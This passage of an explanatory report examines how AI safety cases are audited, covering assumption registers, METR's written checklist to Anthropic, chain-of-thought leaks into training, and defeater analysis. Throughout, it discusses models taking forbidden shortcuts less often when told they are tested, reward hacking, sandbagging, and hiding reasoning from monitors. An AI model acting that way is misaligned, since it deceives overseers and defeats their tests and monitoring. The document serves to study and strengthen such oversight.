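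The developer could object that considering a possibility isn't the same as recognising a fact, but it should still mark the entry false. The condition it set before the result came in was about considering, and a dated record is supposed to prevent a developer from redefining "recognise" after seeing the 96%. It should open a new entry for the narrower claim. The objection does have some merit, because a model that suspected a test in 96% of all its work, including real tasks, would be unable to tell the two apart, and its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. To find out, the developer would need to measure how often the model has the same suspicion in real use.

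The new entry would read, "The model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test." This is closer to what the safety argument needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance*. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader can't tell whether the 43% hides a lot of misbehaviour or very little.

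In an outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task built to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. If that difference carried over to real work, a test that the model recognised would understate the problem by a factor of about five. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

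peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the line was the one that had seemed most revealing in an earlier set of experiments, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, it is instructive how the result came about. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 had cheated in almost none of the runs on most tasks, and for a while peralice thought that Anthropic might have solved simple forms of reward hacking. On a task from another benchmark, which wasn't built as a trap but had a flawed scoring method, the model cheated. peralice had also published an article only four days earlier on how models often keep cheating when it's obvious that they are in a test.

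A register entry about evaluation awareness should apply to one model version and expire when the next one arrives. The new entry for Mythos 5.2 should start as "At risk". The developer could test the assumption by telling the model that it is being tested, or by changing the internal activity that represents a test, and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals because a model can be aware of a test without saying so in its chain of thought. Training could also make a count of written mentions unreliable by suppressing them, as it can with mentions of reward hacking.

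Meanwhile, the developer would rely more on its hedges, such as monitoring the model in real use. The register should show that monitoring also depends on assumptions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the AISI report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in May. An argument that replaces test results with monitoring could therefore be replacing a failed assumption with one that is becoming less reliable. The register will show this only if each entry names the others it depends on.

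### What an auditor can check

Much of the audit is clerical. An auditor can compare scheduled review dates with actual ones, confirm that each owner still works at the company, and look for entries that have never changed. If forty entries all passed review on the same afternoon, somebody probably marked them "no change" without checking them. The auditor can also ask an owner to confirm an entry in writing, as METR did with Anthropic's assumptions in 2025.

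Testing whether the entries are right takes more skill. The auditor might draw five load-bearing entries at random, ask for the data behind each, and repeat one of the measurements. For the evaluation-awareness entry, repeating the measurement would mean reading a sample of test transcripts and counting those in which the model considers that it may be in a test. The auditor should also choose an entry that the company has marked false and check the conclusions in the safety case that depended on it. If they are still there, with the same confidence and the same permissions for the model, the register isn't influencing decisions.

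A register's main weakness is that it contains only the assumptions its authors noticed. Dewar and colleagues found that even organisations that write down their assumptions leave some unstated, and that uncovering these takes study. They recommend searching documents, interviewing people and observing what the organisation does. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had not expected to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. People tend to forget assumptions that seem to have held for a long time, such as the belief that the Nimrod was safe.

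An auditor can find some of the missing assumptions by reading the safety case without looking at the register, listing the assumptions it seems to need, and comparing the two lists. If the auditor lists 20 and the register contains 12 of them, at least eight are missing. The number could be much higher, because an auditor with the same training as the authors will tend to overlook the same things. It would help to use an auditor from a different field or one who has operated the system.

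### Do registers catch errors?

The evidence on assumption registers is about compliance. The NAO's audits show whether departments kept records and had them independently checked. They don't compare projects that kept an assumption log with similar projects that didn't, so they can't show that keeping a log leads people to find false assumptions.

The NAO reports that its auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in one department's models, which nobody independent had verified beforehand. The department corrected both errors before publishing its accounts. These were calculation errors that the auditors found by checking the models, so they are evidence for independent checking, which can take place with or without a register. The Government Analysis Function describes an error the Department for Education made in allocating school funding for 2024–25, which its quality checks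 did not detect. The department investigated why and published an outside review, which praised its openness.

Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method such as Assumption-Based Planning works. Following a single plan for years wouldn't prove it either, they write, unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They propose judging the method by whether planners find it useful, and they call it a success by that measure. This is weak evidence because it is practitioners' own testimony.

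A better test would not be expensive. Britain's energy department already uses a model with planted faults to introduce analysts to its quality assurance logbook. It could give every trainee the model but only half of them the logbook, include some false assumptions among the faults, and count how many each group finds.

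## What happened when METR asked Anthropic to confirm its assumptions in writing?

In late summer 2025, METR sent Anthropic ten assumptions about its Claude Opus 4 model and asked the company to confirm or deny each one in writing, with a brief explanation. METR calls this list an *assurance checklist* and had used a similar one with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. Anthropic answered that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report before publishing it.

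So a written question can expose a false assumption. But within a year, Anthropic disclosed that reward functions had also had access to the chains of thought of seven later models.

### What Anthropic claimed and what METR saw

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for the full argument about misalignment that Anthropic's safety policy requires once a model passes a certain capability threshold. They said they knew of no leading developer that had completed such an argument. They called it a "risk report" because they were estimating the current risk and did not want to imply that they had shown it to be below some fixed limit. They estimated that Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage.

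The argument had three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work; it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. Anthropic then went through nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

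Of the three claims, the one about hiding depends most on whether training had put pressure on the chain of thought.

On August 20, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft. It also shared a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to determine that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. METR could talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model. Anthropic had already prepared much of this material for other purposes, and the checklist gave METR a way to ask about anything missing from it.

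### The ten assumptions

Three of the ten statements were about access: METR could use the model well enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen, Anthropic wasn't withholding tools or settings that unlocked further abilities, and METR could read the raw chain of thought. Others covered ways the model might be more capable than it looked. For example, Anthropic had to confirm that it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous capabilities, and that the model did not do large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next.

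The entry on the chain of thought had four parts:

- The chain of thought came from pretraining and from reward for outcomes, and nobody had summarised or altered it.
- Anthropic had not directly trained it to be readable or to win human approval.
- The model had received no penalty for writing about scheming, deception, reward hacking or similar behaviour.
- Nobody had observed it to be less readable or less faithful than the chains of thought of other models.

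Five of the ten statements are about what Anthropic knew or had observed. One is that there are "no known reasons" to think the model's test results are particularly misleading. A company can truthfully confirm such a statement without having looked for evidence against it. For *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance in tests), METR addressed this by having Anthropic confirm both that it had not seen the behaviour and that it had run monitoring that should have detected it. The chain-of-thought entry had no such requirement, so someone could have answered it from memory.

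METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR does not report whether Anthropic agreed. It separately asked about whistleblowing, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage risk.

METR then got permission to interview employees who had *not* seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. These two checks interfere with each other, because an employee who has read the answers can no longer be interviewed blind. It would be better to hold the interviews first and circulate the answers afterwards.

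Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could also approach other employees privately. By publication, METR had conducted one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies. This is very little evidence, because if one in ten relevant employees knew something that contradicted an answer, an interview with one of them chosen at random would have only a 10% chance of revealing it. Ten interviews would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

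### The answer that changed

After reading the checklist answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more detail in five areas: the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, the whistleblowing question, and training pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic supplied further evidence on the first two. It also explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power, although METR could not directly verify the estimates.

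Redwood Research attributes the exposure in Opus 4 to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. It doesn't seem to have been a software bug. If Redwood is right, Anthropic may have had no running record of the training pressure to consult when the checklist arrived.

"Negligible" was also a poor answer to accept because it has no threshold. If METR had asked for the percentage of training episodes in which a reward function could see the chain of thought, Anthropic would have had to count those episodes or admit that it couldn't. Anthropic began publishing such percentages in 2026.

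After the correction, METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough for hidden motives to matter much. METR had expected the argument to depend on the assumptions on its checklist. This one supported the claim that the model could not hide its reasoning, but the overall conclusion did not depend on it.

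Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and the reviews led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially and supported changes to training meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Outsiders can't see exactly what changed in the report because the August draft isn't public.

### What METR still disputed

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of which METR added during the revisions, so METR must have removed more than 11 of the original 23. METR credits Anthropic with addressing many of them.

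Two of the three remaining significant issues follow from the corrected assumption. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly hide a deceptive motive, because it would have to devise the strategy without writing any of it down. METR replied that the model might leave out such reasoning from habit rather than as a strategy, because training could have made it intuitive not to write about misaligned goals, especially if the model had been penalised for doing so. METR made a similar point about evaluation awareness, arguing that a model might learn to recognise tests without reasoning about them in words, and that Anthropic had therefore overstated how far it could trust its alignment tests. The third issue is that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

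Most of the minor issues were weak inferences. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign that it would struggle with complex plans. METR considered this barely any evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

Anthropic had observed that mentions of reward hacking in the chain of thought fell during training at the same rate as the hacks it caught in the model's code. It argued that mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacks. METR did not find this obvious, and although the issue was minor, it has become more interesting since.

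A year later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the training run in which the share of unmentioned reward hacks more than tripled. It explained that Google had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic had predicted this pattern for a model that was learning to hide, so the Google run gives Anthropic's reasoning some support. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Anthropic could compare only the hacks and mentions it caught. If Opus 4 had also learned to make its hacks harder to spot in the code, both numbers would have fallen together.

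### The same assumption in 2026

Anthropic next found the problem in Claude Opus 4.6. This time a technical error had exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of training samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should then have reworked its development process to prevent a repeat.

Another error was already affecting the same model. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that reward code could access the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and that the same fault had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, that any team could have made the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking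 all of their work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the leaks in its section on failures of the safety process. thezvi quotes the estimates and describes them as lower bounds: 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The August figures cover only leaked episodes that Anthropic went on to train on, which may explain why the figure for Mythos Preview fell from 8% to 5.1%.

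Anthropic's view of the damage also changed. In April it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, it believed the leaks had made the model's chain of thought substantially less useful for monitoring, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

OpenAI had the same problem. Redwood Research, while criticising Anthropic, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping chains of thought out of training, because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write down their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later built a system to detect training on chains of thought automatically and scanned its past runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the scan found that models grading some of the training for OpenAI's recent releases had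 been able to read the chains of thought. So even well-informed outsiders could not tell from the models' behaviour that the assumption was false.

### How much Anthropic relied on the assumption

Anthropic says its conclusions do not depend on models reporting their reasoning honestly. In the April update, it wrote that it had "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. Anthropic relied on the weaker claim that if Mythos Preview doesn't write about a topic, it probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it, because long chains of reasoning need the written text. As partial support, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well, which suggests that the original wording contained no hidden code.

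Anthropic also measured directly whether the model could keep a secret. In a test called SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. This is a sensible way to rely less on the training history, because a model that had learned to hide its reasoning should score higher, whatever the cause. But Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview could probably tell it was being tested, and that deliberate underperformance couldn't be ruled out. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the model didn't hold back, which is hard to check.

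The 2025 conclusion had also held because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex work. Anthropic could mostly no longer rely on this by April 2026, when it wrote that Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task in the sabotage scenarios if it was unmonitored and could retry after failing. Anthropic therefore had to argue that the model couldn't do these tasks secretly and reliably. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk at that capability level, but that more capable models would need a higher standard of rigour.

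Many of Anthropic's claims depend on its claim that models lack strong covert capabilities. In August, its evidence for that claim included how often models unintentionally revealed secrets in their chains of thought. Anthropic can therefore fairly say that it doesn't trust the chain of thought to be honest, but its argument still depends on models being bad at controlling what they write there. Training against the chain of thought could make them better at controlling it.

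### Testing what the reward function receives

Redwood Research proposed two tests that would check the training process itself: reading 100 random reward inputs, and altering the chain of thought to see whether the score changes. If a share *p* of episodes is faulty, the chance that *n* independent random samples all miss the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For the leaks that Anthropic has disclosed, the formula gives these chances:

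| Leak | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April estimate) | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview (August estimate) | 5.1% | 0.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 6% | 110 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 24% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 76% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6 (August estimate) | 0.2% | 82% | about 1,500 |
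| Opus 4.6 (first error, at most) | 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

A careful person could read 213 samples in a few days, so hand-checking could have caught most of the larger leaks, though it would probably have missed the smaller ones.

The calculation assumes that every episode is equally likely to be drawn, that draws are independent, and that the checker always recognises reasoning text. But real faults come in clusters. Suppose the checker picks ten training tasks at random and reads ten episodes from each, and that each task is either entirely faulty or entirely sound. The 100 samples then provide only about as much information as ten independent ones, and the chance of missing the 8% fault rises from 0.02% to 43% (0.92¹⁰).

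Clustering can also make an error easier to find if the checker knows where to look. The first Opus 4.6 error was concentrated near the end of training. If it had all fallen in the last 1% of episodes, it could have affected up to 1% of them, and a checker who sampled 100 of those episodes would have had up to a 63% chance of finding it.

Altering the chain of thought is the better test for rare faults, because a program can do it on a very large number of episodes. Some reward functions give slightly different scores each time, so the program first has to measure this ordinary variation. If altering the chain of thought changes the score by more than that, the chain of thought is influencing the reward.

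It would be better for the program to insert a passage in which the model plans to cheat than to swap one harmless sentence for another, because the swap might not affect the reward if the reward function penalises only incriminating passages.

Reading samples shows whether the reward function receives the chain of thought, and altering that text shows whether it affects the reward. A program that only checks whether the model saved the right file would give the same score whatever the reasoning said, so a leak would do little harm. Anthropic said that in some cases its leaks had reached preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Those models could easily give a lower score when the reasoning admits an intention to cut corners.

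Even if both tests found no problem, the chain of thought could still be misleading, because neither test would detect pressure that comes from outside the reward function. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic trained it to imitate transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the accidental leaks aren't the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, so training their answers to look good also affects their thinking.

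### What the written answers can and can't establish

In 2025, Anthropic already had the evidence that contradicted its answer, and METR's follow-up question gave someone a reason to look for it. Written confirmation works well in that situation because it takes little effort and leaves a statement that can later be shown to be wrong.

Written confirmation works badly when nobody at the company knows the answer. Suppose METR had sent the same checklist after Anthropic found the first error in Opus 4.6. Anthropic would honestly have replied that the leak affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Its August estimate for the same model was 0.2%, at least 20 times as high. Asking for details might not have helped either, because Anthropic hadn't noticed the larger error. The checklist needed to include questions about what test Anthropic had run and how small a leak the test could have found.

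A deliberate lie would also be hard to catch. METR relied on interviews to guard against lying, but it completed only one. Access has varied since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's report, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data.

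The main obstacle for everyone outside METR is that METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. It published the questions and confirmed that Anthropic had completed the checklist. Readers know that one answer was wrong and that there had been some training pressure on the chain of thought, but they can't tell which of the other nine assumptions Anthropic confirmed, denied or qualified, or what reasons it gave.

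Publishing the answers would also let others measure how reliable such answers are. Anthropic has since disclosed many details about its training, so anyone with the 2025 answers could count how many had turned out to be false. Some of the explanations probably contain trade secrets, but a list of ten assumptions marked "confirmed", "denied" or "partly confirmed" would reveal much less. If even that is too sensitive at release, Anthropic could let METR publish it a year later.

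## How does defeater analysis test a safety argument?

An assumption register contains only the assumptions its authors noticed, and *defeater analysis* helps find others. A team or an outside reviewer goes through the safety case one piece at a time and writes down defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt it. Each defeater stays on the record until someone removes it with evidence, changes the argument to address it, or knowingly accepts it.

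The term *defeater* comes from the study of *defeasible reasoning*, in which good premises support a conclusion but new information can still overturn it. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) adapted the idea for safety cases. One of its examples is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the conclusion (Harry renounced his citizenship). An *undermining* defeater discredits the evidence (Harry was born in London). An *undercutting* defeater breaks the step between them (both of Harry's parents were foreigners who hadn't settled in Bermuda, so being born there didn't make him British). With an undermining or undercutting defeater, Harry may still be British, but this argument no longer shows it.

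Suppose a developer claims that its monitor would catch a model sabotaging code, because researchers pasted sabotage into 100 transcripts and the monitor flagged 97 of them.

- **Rebutting:** an engineer finds real sabotage in last month's work that the monitor let through.
- **Undermining:** the researchers ran the test on an older version of the monitor.
- **Undercutting:** the figure of 97 is correct, but the pasted sabotage came without the excuses that a real saboteur might write.

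Each type of defeater needs a different response. The developer has to answer the rebutting defeater by fixing the monitor or giving up the claim. It can answer the undermining one by rerunning the same test on the current version. The undercutting one requires a different test, because another thousand pasted transcripts won't help. Undercutting defeaters are also the easiest to overlook, since every statement in the safety case can still be true. Boeing's simulator test had this kind of gap.

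### Eliminative argumentation

Most safety cases collect evidence in favour of a claim. Following the philosopher Francis Bacon, *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposed instead that people should gain confidence in a claim only as they remove reasons to doubt it. Engineers now usually call this method *eliminative argumentation*. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

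Their worked example is a medical device with a keypad that users must not misread. It goes like this:

1. **State the claim.** The keypad markings are unambiguous.
2. **List the ways it could be false.** Experts might find a marking that people could read in two ways, or users might make errors because of one.
3. **Bring evidence against each.** A design review found no ambiguities, and the usage logs show no such errors.
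4. **Look for doubts about that evidence and what follows from it.** The experts might have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs might be inaccurate. There might have been too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions.
5. **Remove what you can and report the rest.** The example ends with four of these six doubts removed. Nobody has yet shown that the users and the conditions were typical.

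The result is written 4|6 and read "four out of six". The two doubts from step 2 don't count separately, because the six more specific ones have replaced them.

Under this method, a successful test has no value unless it removes a doubt. The 2012 report gives the example of a program made of four blocks of code and a test that runs three of them. Passing the test removes the doubt that one of those three blocks fails every time it runs. Running the same test again would add nothing, because the fourth block would still be untested. Similarly, a developer that adds 500 more questions of the same kind to a capability test addresses only the doubt that the sample was too small.

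The software company BlackBerry QNX has adopted the method. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the company reports that it asks engineers to argue that the system is *unsafe*, which it describes as a positive use of confirmation bias. This is a sensible answer to Leveson's criticism of safety cases. But it is the company's own account, and an engineer with a deadline could still fill the list with doubts that are easy to remove.

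### Why "8 of 10 removed" does not mean 80%

Suppose a team lists ten defeaters and removes eight. It reports its confidence as 8|10, however likely the remaining two are to be true. If those two are independent and nothing else could make the claim false, the claim has a 98% chance of being true when each defeater has a 1% chance of being true (0.99²), but only a 49% chance when each has a 30% chance (0.7²).

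The count also depends on how finely the team divides its doubts, so it can change even when the AI system is no more or less safe. Splitting one of the two remaining doubts into three more specific ones changes 8|10 to 8|12. Adding ten trivial doubts and eliminating them all changes 8|10 to 18|20.

Goodenough and colleagues warn that 3/4 does not mean 75%, and that simplifying 2/4 to 1/2 would hide one of the two remaining doubts. In the 2013 paper, they call the denominator "not so interesting" and direct attention to the doubts that remain. A reviewer who receives only the count should therefore ask for the list of doubts.

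Graydon (2016) raises a more basic objection in the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*. The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it for *ranks*. Cohen ordered the tests in a field of science, starting with the factors most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong, and each test also varied every factor the earlier tests had varied. A hypothesis that passed the third test had therefore passed the first two, and had better support than one that failed the third. A safety team's defeaters have no such order. Two arguments can both score 4|6 after removing different doubts, and the score doesn't show which is stronger.

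Cohen considered counting the tests passed but rejected the idea, partly because some tests reveal far more than others. Graydon adds that ranks can't be added or multiplied, though some safety researchers had proposed doing so. The report recommends giving the safety engineers' count a different name and studying whether it is valid.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A team using it first builds an ordinary argument for the claim, then searches systematically for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge the result by whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how the argument stood up to debate, and what risks remain.

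*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules for handling doubts. A reviewer can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the argument. The affected claim then becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, so one open doubt about one test result is enough to leave the top claim, "the system is safe", unsupported. The claim doesn't become "false", because a gap in the argument doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

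The team then investigates the doubt and, if it thinks the doubt is mistaken, can attack it with a second defeater. In the paper's example, an electrician claims that a new light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. A reviewer objects that any of them might soon fail. The electrician replies that the bulb is a long-life LED, which defeats the doubt about the bulb. The doubts about the switch and wiring remain, so the electrician has to expand the claim to cover the near future and argue for that too. A second defeater has to add new information, as the reply about the LED does, because merely denying the objection would leave the electrician with the original claim and the same doubt about it.

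If the doubt turns out to be justified, the team has to change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless the doubt is minor enough to accept as a residual doubt. In that case, the team must justify in writing why it accepts the doubt, covering both how likely the problem is and how much harm it could do.

Assurance 2.0 aims for *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that the team has considered objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change its judgement. This is much more demanding than eliminative argumentation, which can report a score of 8|10 when two of ten doubts remain. In Assurance 2.0, an argument with two credible doubts outstanding is unfinished.

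The doubts that the team refuted may be the most useful part of the record for an outsider. The Assurance 2.0 software can keep them as commentary, but it can also hide them, because some engineers think evaluators should see only the finished argument. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". An auditor should still ask to see the refuted doubts, because the finished argument looks the same whether or not the team was right to refute them.

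### Nobody can show that the list is complete

Defeater analysis may still miss a dangerous defeater that nobody wrote down. Goodenough and colleagues compare defeaters to hazards and say that a team will never identify all of either.

They reply that every safety argument has this problem, whether or not it lists its doubts. At some point a team decides it has considered enough doubts and moves on. Eliminative argumentation lets a reviewer see where the team stopped and propose another doubt. The keypad example includes a standing defeater for the possibility that the team missed something: "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified".

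The reply gives a reason to prefer this kind of safety case to others, since an argument with a list of doubts is easier to criticise than one without, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the conclusion. The problem is worse for Assurance 2.0, where a finished case is supposed to leave no credible doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this is a human judgement, and that it may rest on a hazard analysis that nobody can declare perfect. Their rules cover how to record and resolve doubts, but leave how to find them to a separate document. An outsider should therefore take "indefeasible" to mean that people looked hard and found no further objections, and should ask who looked and for how long. Experiments with planted flaws can give some idea of how many objections such people usually miss.

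Completeness is harder to achieve for AI than for a keypad. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, discuss an argument that a model poses no risk of *new kinds* of cyberattack. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument relies on spotting new attacks after release. But monitoring might miss them, and someone has to estimate the harm from an unknown attack before accepting that residual doubt. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand any kind of attack, so that safety depends less on a complete list.

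### A worked example: the model failed the tests, so it can't do it

An *inability argument* is an argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm. The simplest version is "The model failed our dangerous-capability tests, so it lacks the capability." Barrett and colleagues work from Goemans and colleagues' template for an inability argument about hacking, which lists eight defeaters. Three of the four defeaters below are adapted from that template. The numbers below are invented.

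Suppose the developer tested the model on 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and its average score was far below the level the developer considers dangerous.

| Defeater | Type | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average hides success on a few dangerous tasks. | Undermining | Reports each task separately and runs more attempts | Removed |
| An attacker could train the model further on hacking data. | Undercutting | Limits the claim to the model without further training | Claim narrowed |
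| Someone outside the test team has already got the model to do it. | Rebutting | Searches usage logs and asks outside testers, and finds no case | Accepted as a residual doubt, with a named owner |
| The model did badly on purpose. | Undercutting | Has no test that would settle it | Open |

*The doubt about the average* takes two rounds to remove. The developer checks the results for each task and finds no successes. A reviewer then points out that a model able to do a task one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and an attacker can keep trying. This is a valid defeater of the developer's refutation, so the developer runs 300 attempts at each task, and the model fails them all. A model with a 1% success rate on a task would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the reviewer agrees to close the doubt.

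*The doubt about further training* is justified, because the tests give little evidence of what the model could do after an attacker had trained it. The developer can't refute this doubt, so it narrows the claim to the model as it runs on the developer's own servers. The narrower claim relies on the assumption that nobody steals the model, and that assumption needs its own entry in the assumption register.

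*The doubt about deliberate failure* is unresolved. Developers often train a model on the test tasks to bring out abilities it hasn't shown, but Goemans and colleagues note that a scheming model might resist this training too.

How much this matters depends on how often a capable model would hide its ability. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend comparing how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. A model without the capability would certainly fail every test. Suppose a model with the capability would fail them all on purpose with probability *h*, and would otherwise succeed at least once. Failing every test is then 1/*h* times as likely for a model without the capability as for a model with it. If *h* is 10%, the failures are fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the capability (a factor of ten). If *h* is 50%, the factor is only two,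 and if a capable model would always hide its ability, the failures are no evidence.

Until that doubt is resolved, the developer can't support the claim that the model lacks the capability. It could still defend a claim like this: "Without further training, the model completed none of our 40 hacking tasks in 300 attempts at each. If it was trying, its success rate on any one of them is probably below 1%." This claim is about what the model did, so a company that wants to release the model will need other safeguards in case it was not trying. Barrett and colleagues expected stronger kinds of argument to replace inability arguments as models improved. Anthropic has already had to change its argument about sabotage in this way.

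### Defeater Cards

A table like the one above leaves out most of what an auditor would want to know, such as who raised each doubt and why the team closed it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form with one card per defeater. They reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and on documentation in related fields, and derived 16 criteria for a good record. The card has seven main parts, plus space for comments.

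| Part of the card | Fields | Criteria it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | Version and phase in which the defeater was found; trail of contributions and challenges |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | How it was discovered; what event brought it to light |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | Reasons for raising, prioritising or dismissing it; its premises; severity and likelihood; challenges and replies |
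| Who? | People or tools involved, expertise | Contributors' background |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase | Adds detail on the triggering event and the phase |
| Where? | Component, operating context | Conditions in which it applies; part of the system affected |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability, limitations, residual risks | Mitigation and its limits; triggers for another look; remaining risk; quality of the mitigation; progress towards a resolution |

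When the team dismisses a doubt, it keeps the card and writes the reason under "Rationale". Gohar and colleagues consider openness especially important here, because it lets an auditor check the reasoning. For the doubt about average scores, the entry might read: "Dismissed. The model never succeeded in 300 attempts at each of 40 tasks. Ten attempts were too few, as the reviewer pointed out. Reopen for any new model version." The paper's examples for the status field are "open", "mitigated" and "residual". A company that uses the cards should add "dismissed", so that an auditor can find all the dismissals and read them together.

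The "Who?" part describes contributors' professional backgrounds but doesn't identify them, to protect their privacy. An auditor needs names to interview contributors, just as with the owner of a register entry, so the company should keep the names in a separate, confidential file.

One of the two published case studies concerns a drone that must detect other aircraft. The safety case assumed that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce each other's errors, and the drone was late to take evasive action in two of eight test flights. A one-line defeater would have left out this useful detail. The example also shows how easily such records go wrong, because the affected claim is G1.2 in the paper's text but C3.2 on the card.

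There is no evidence yet that the cards help people find more errors. The team filled in the two case studies itself, published twelve more cards, and left user studies to future work. It also warns of "defeater hacking", in which a company leaves out or misclassifies serious doubts and documents minor ones thoroughly. An auditor can't find an omitted doubt from the cards alone, because it has no card. As with an assumption register, the auditor would need an independent list to compare them with.

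### Who should look for defeaters?

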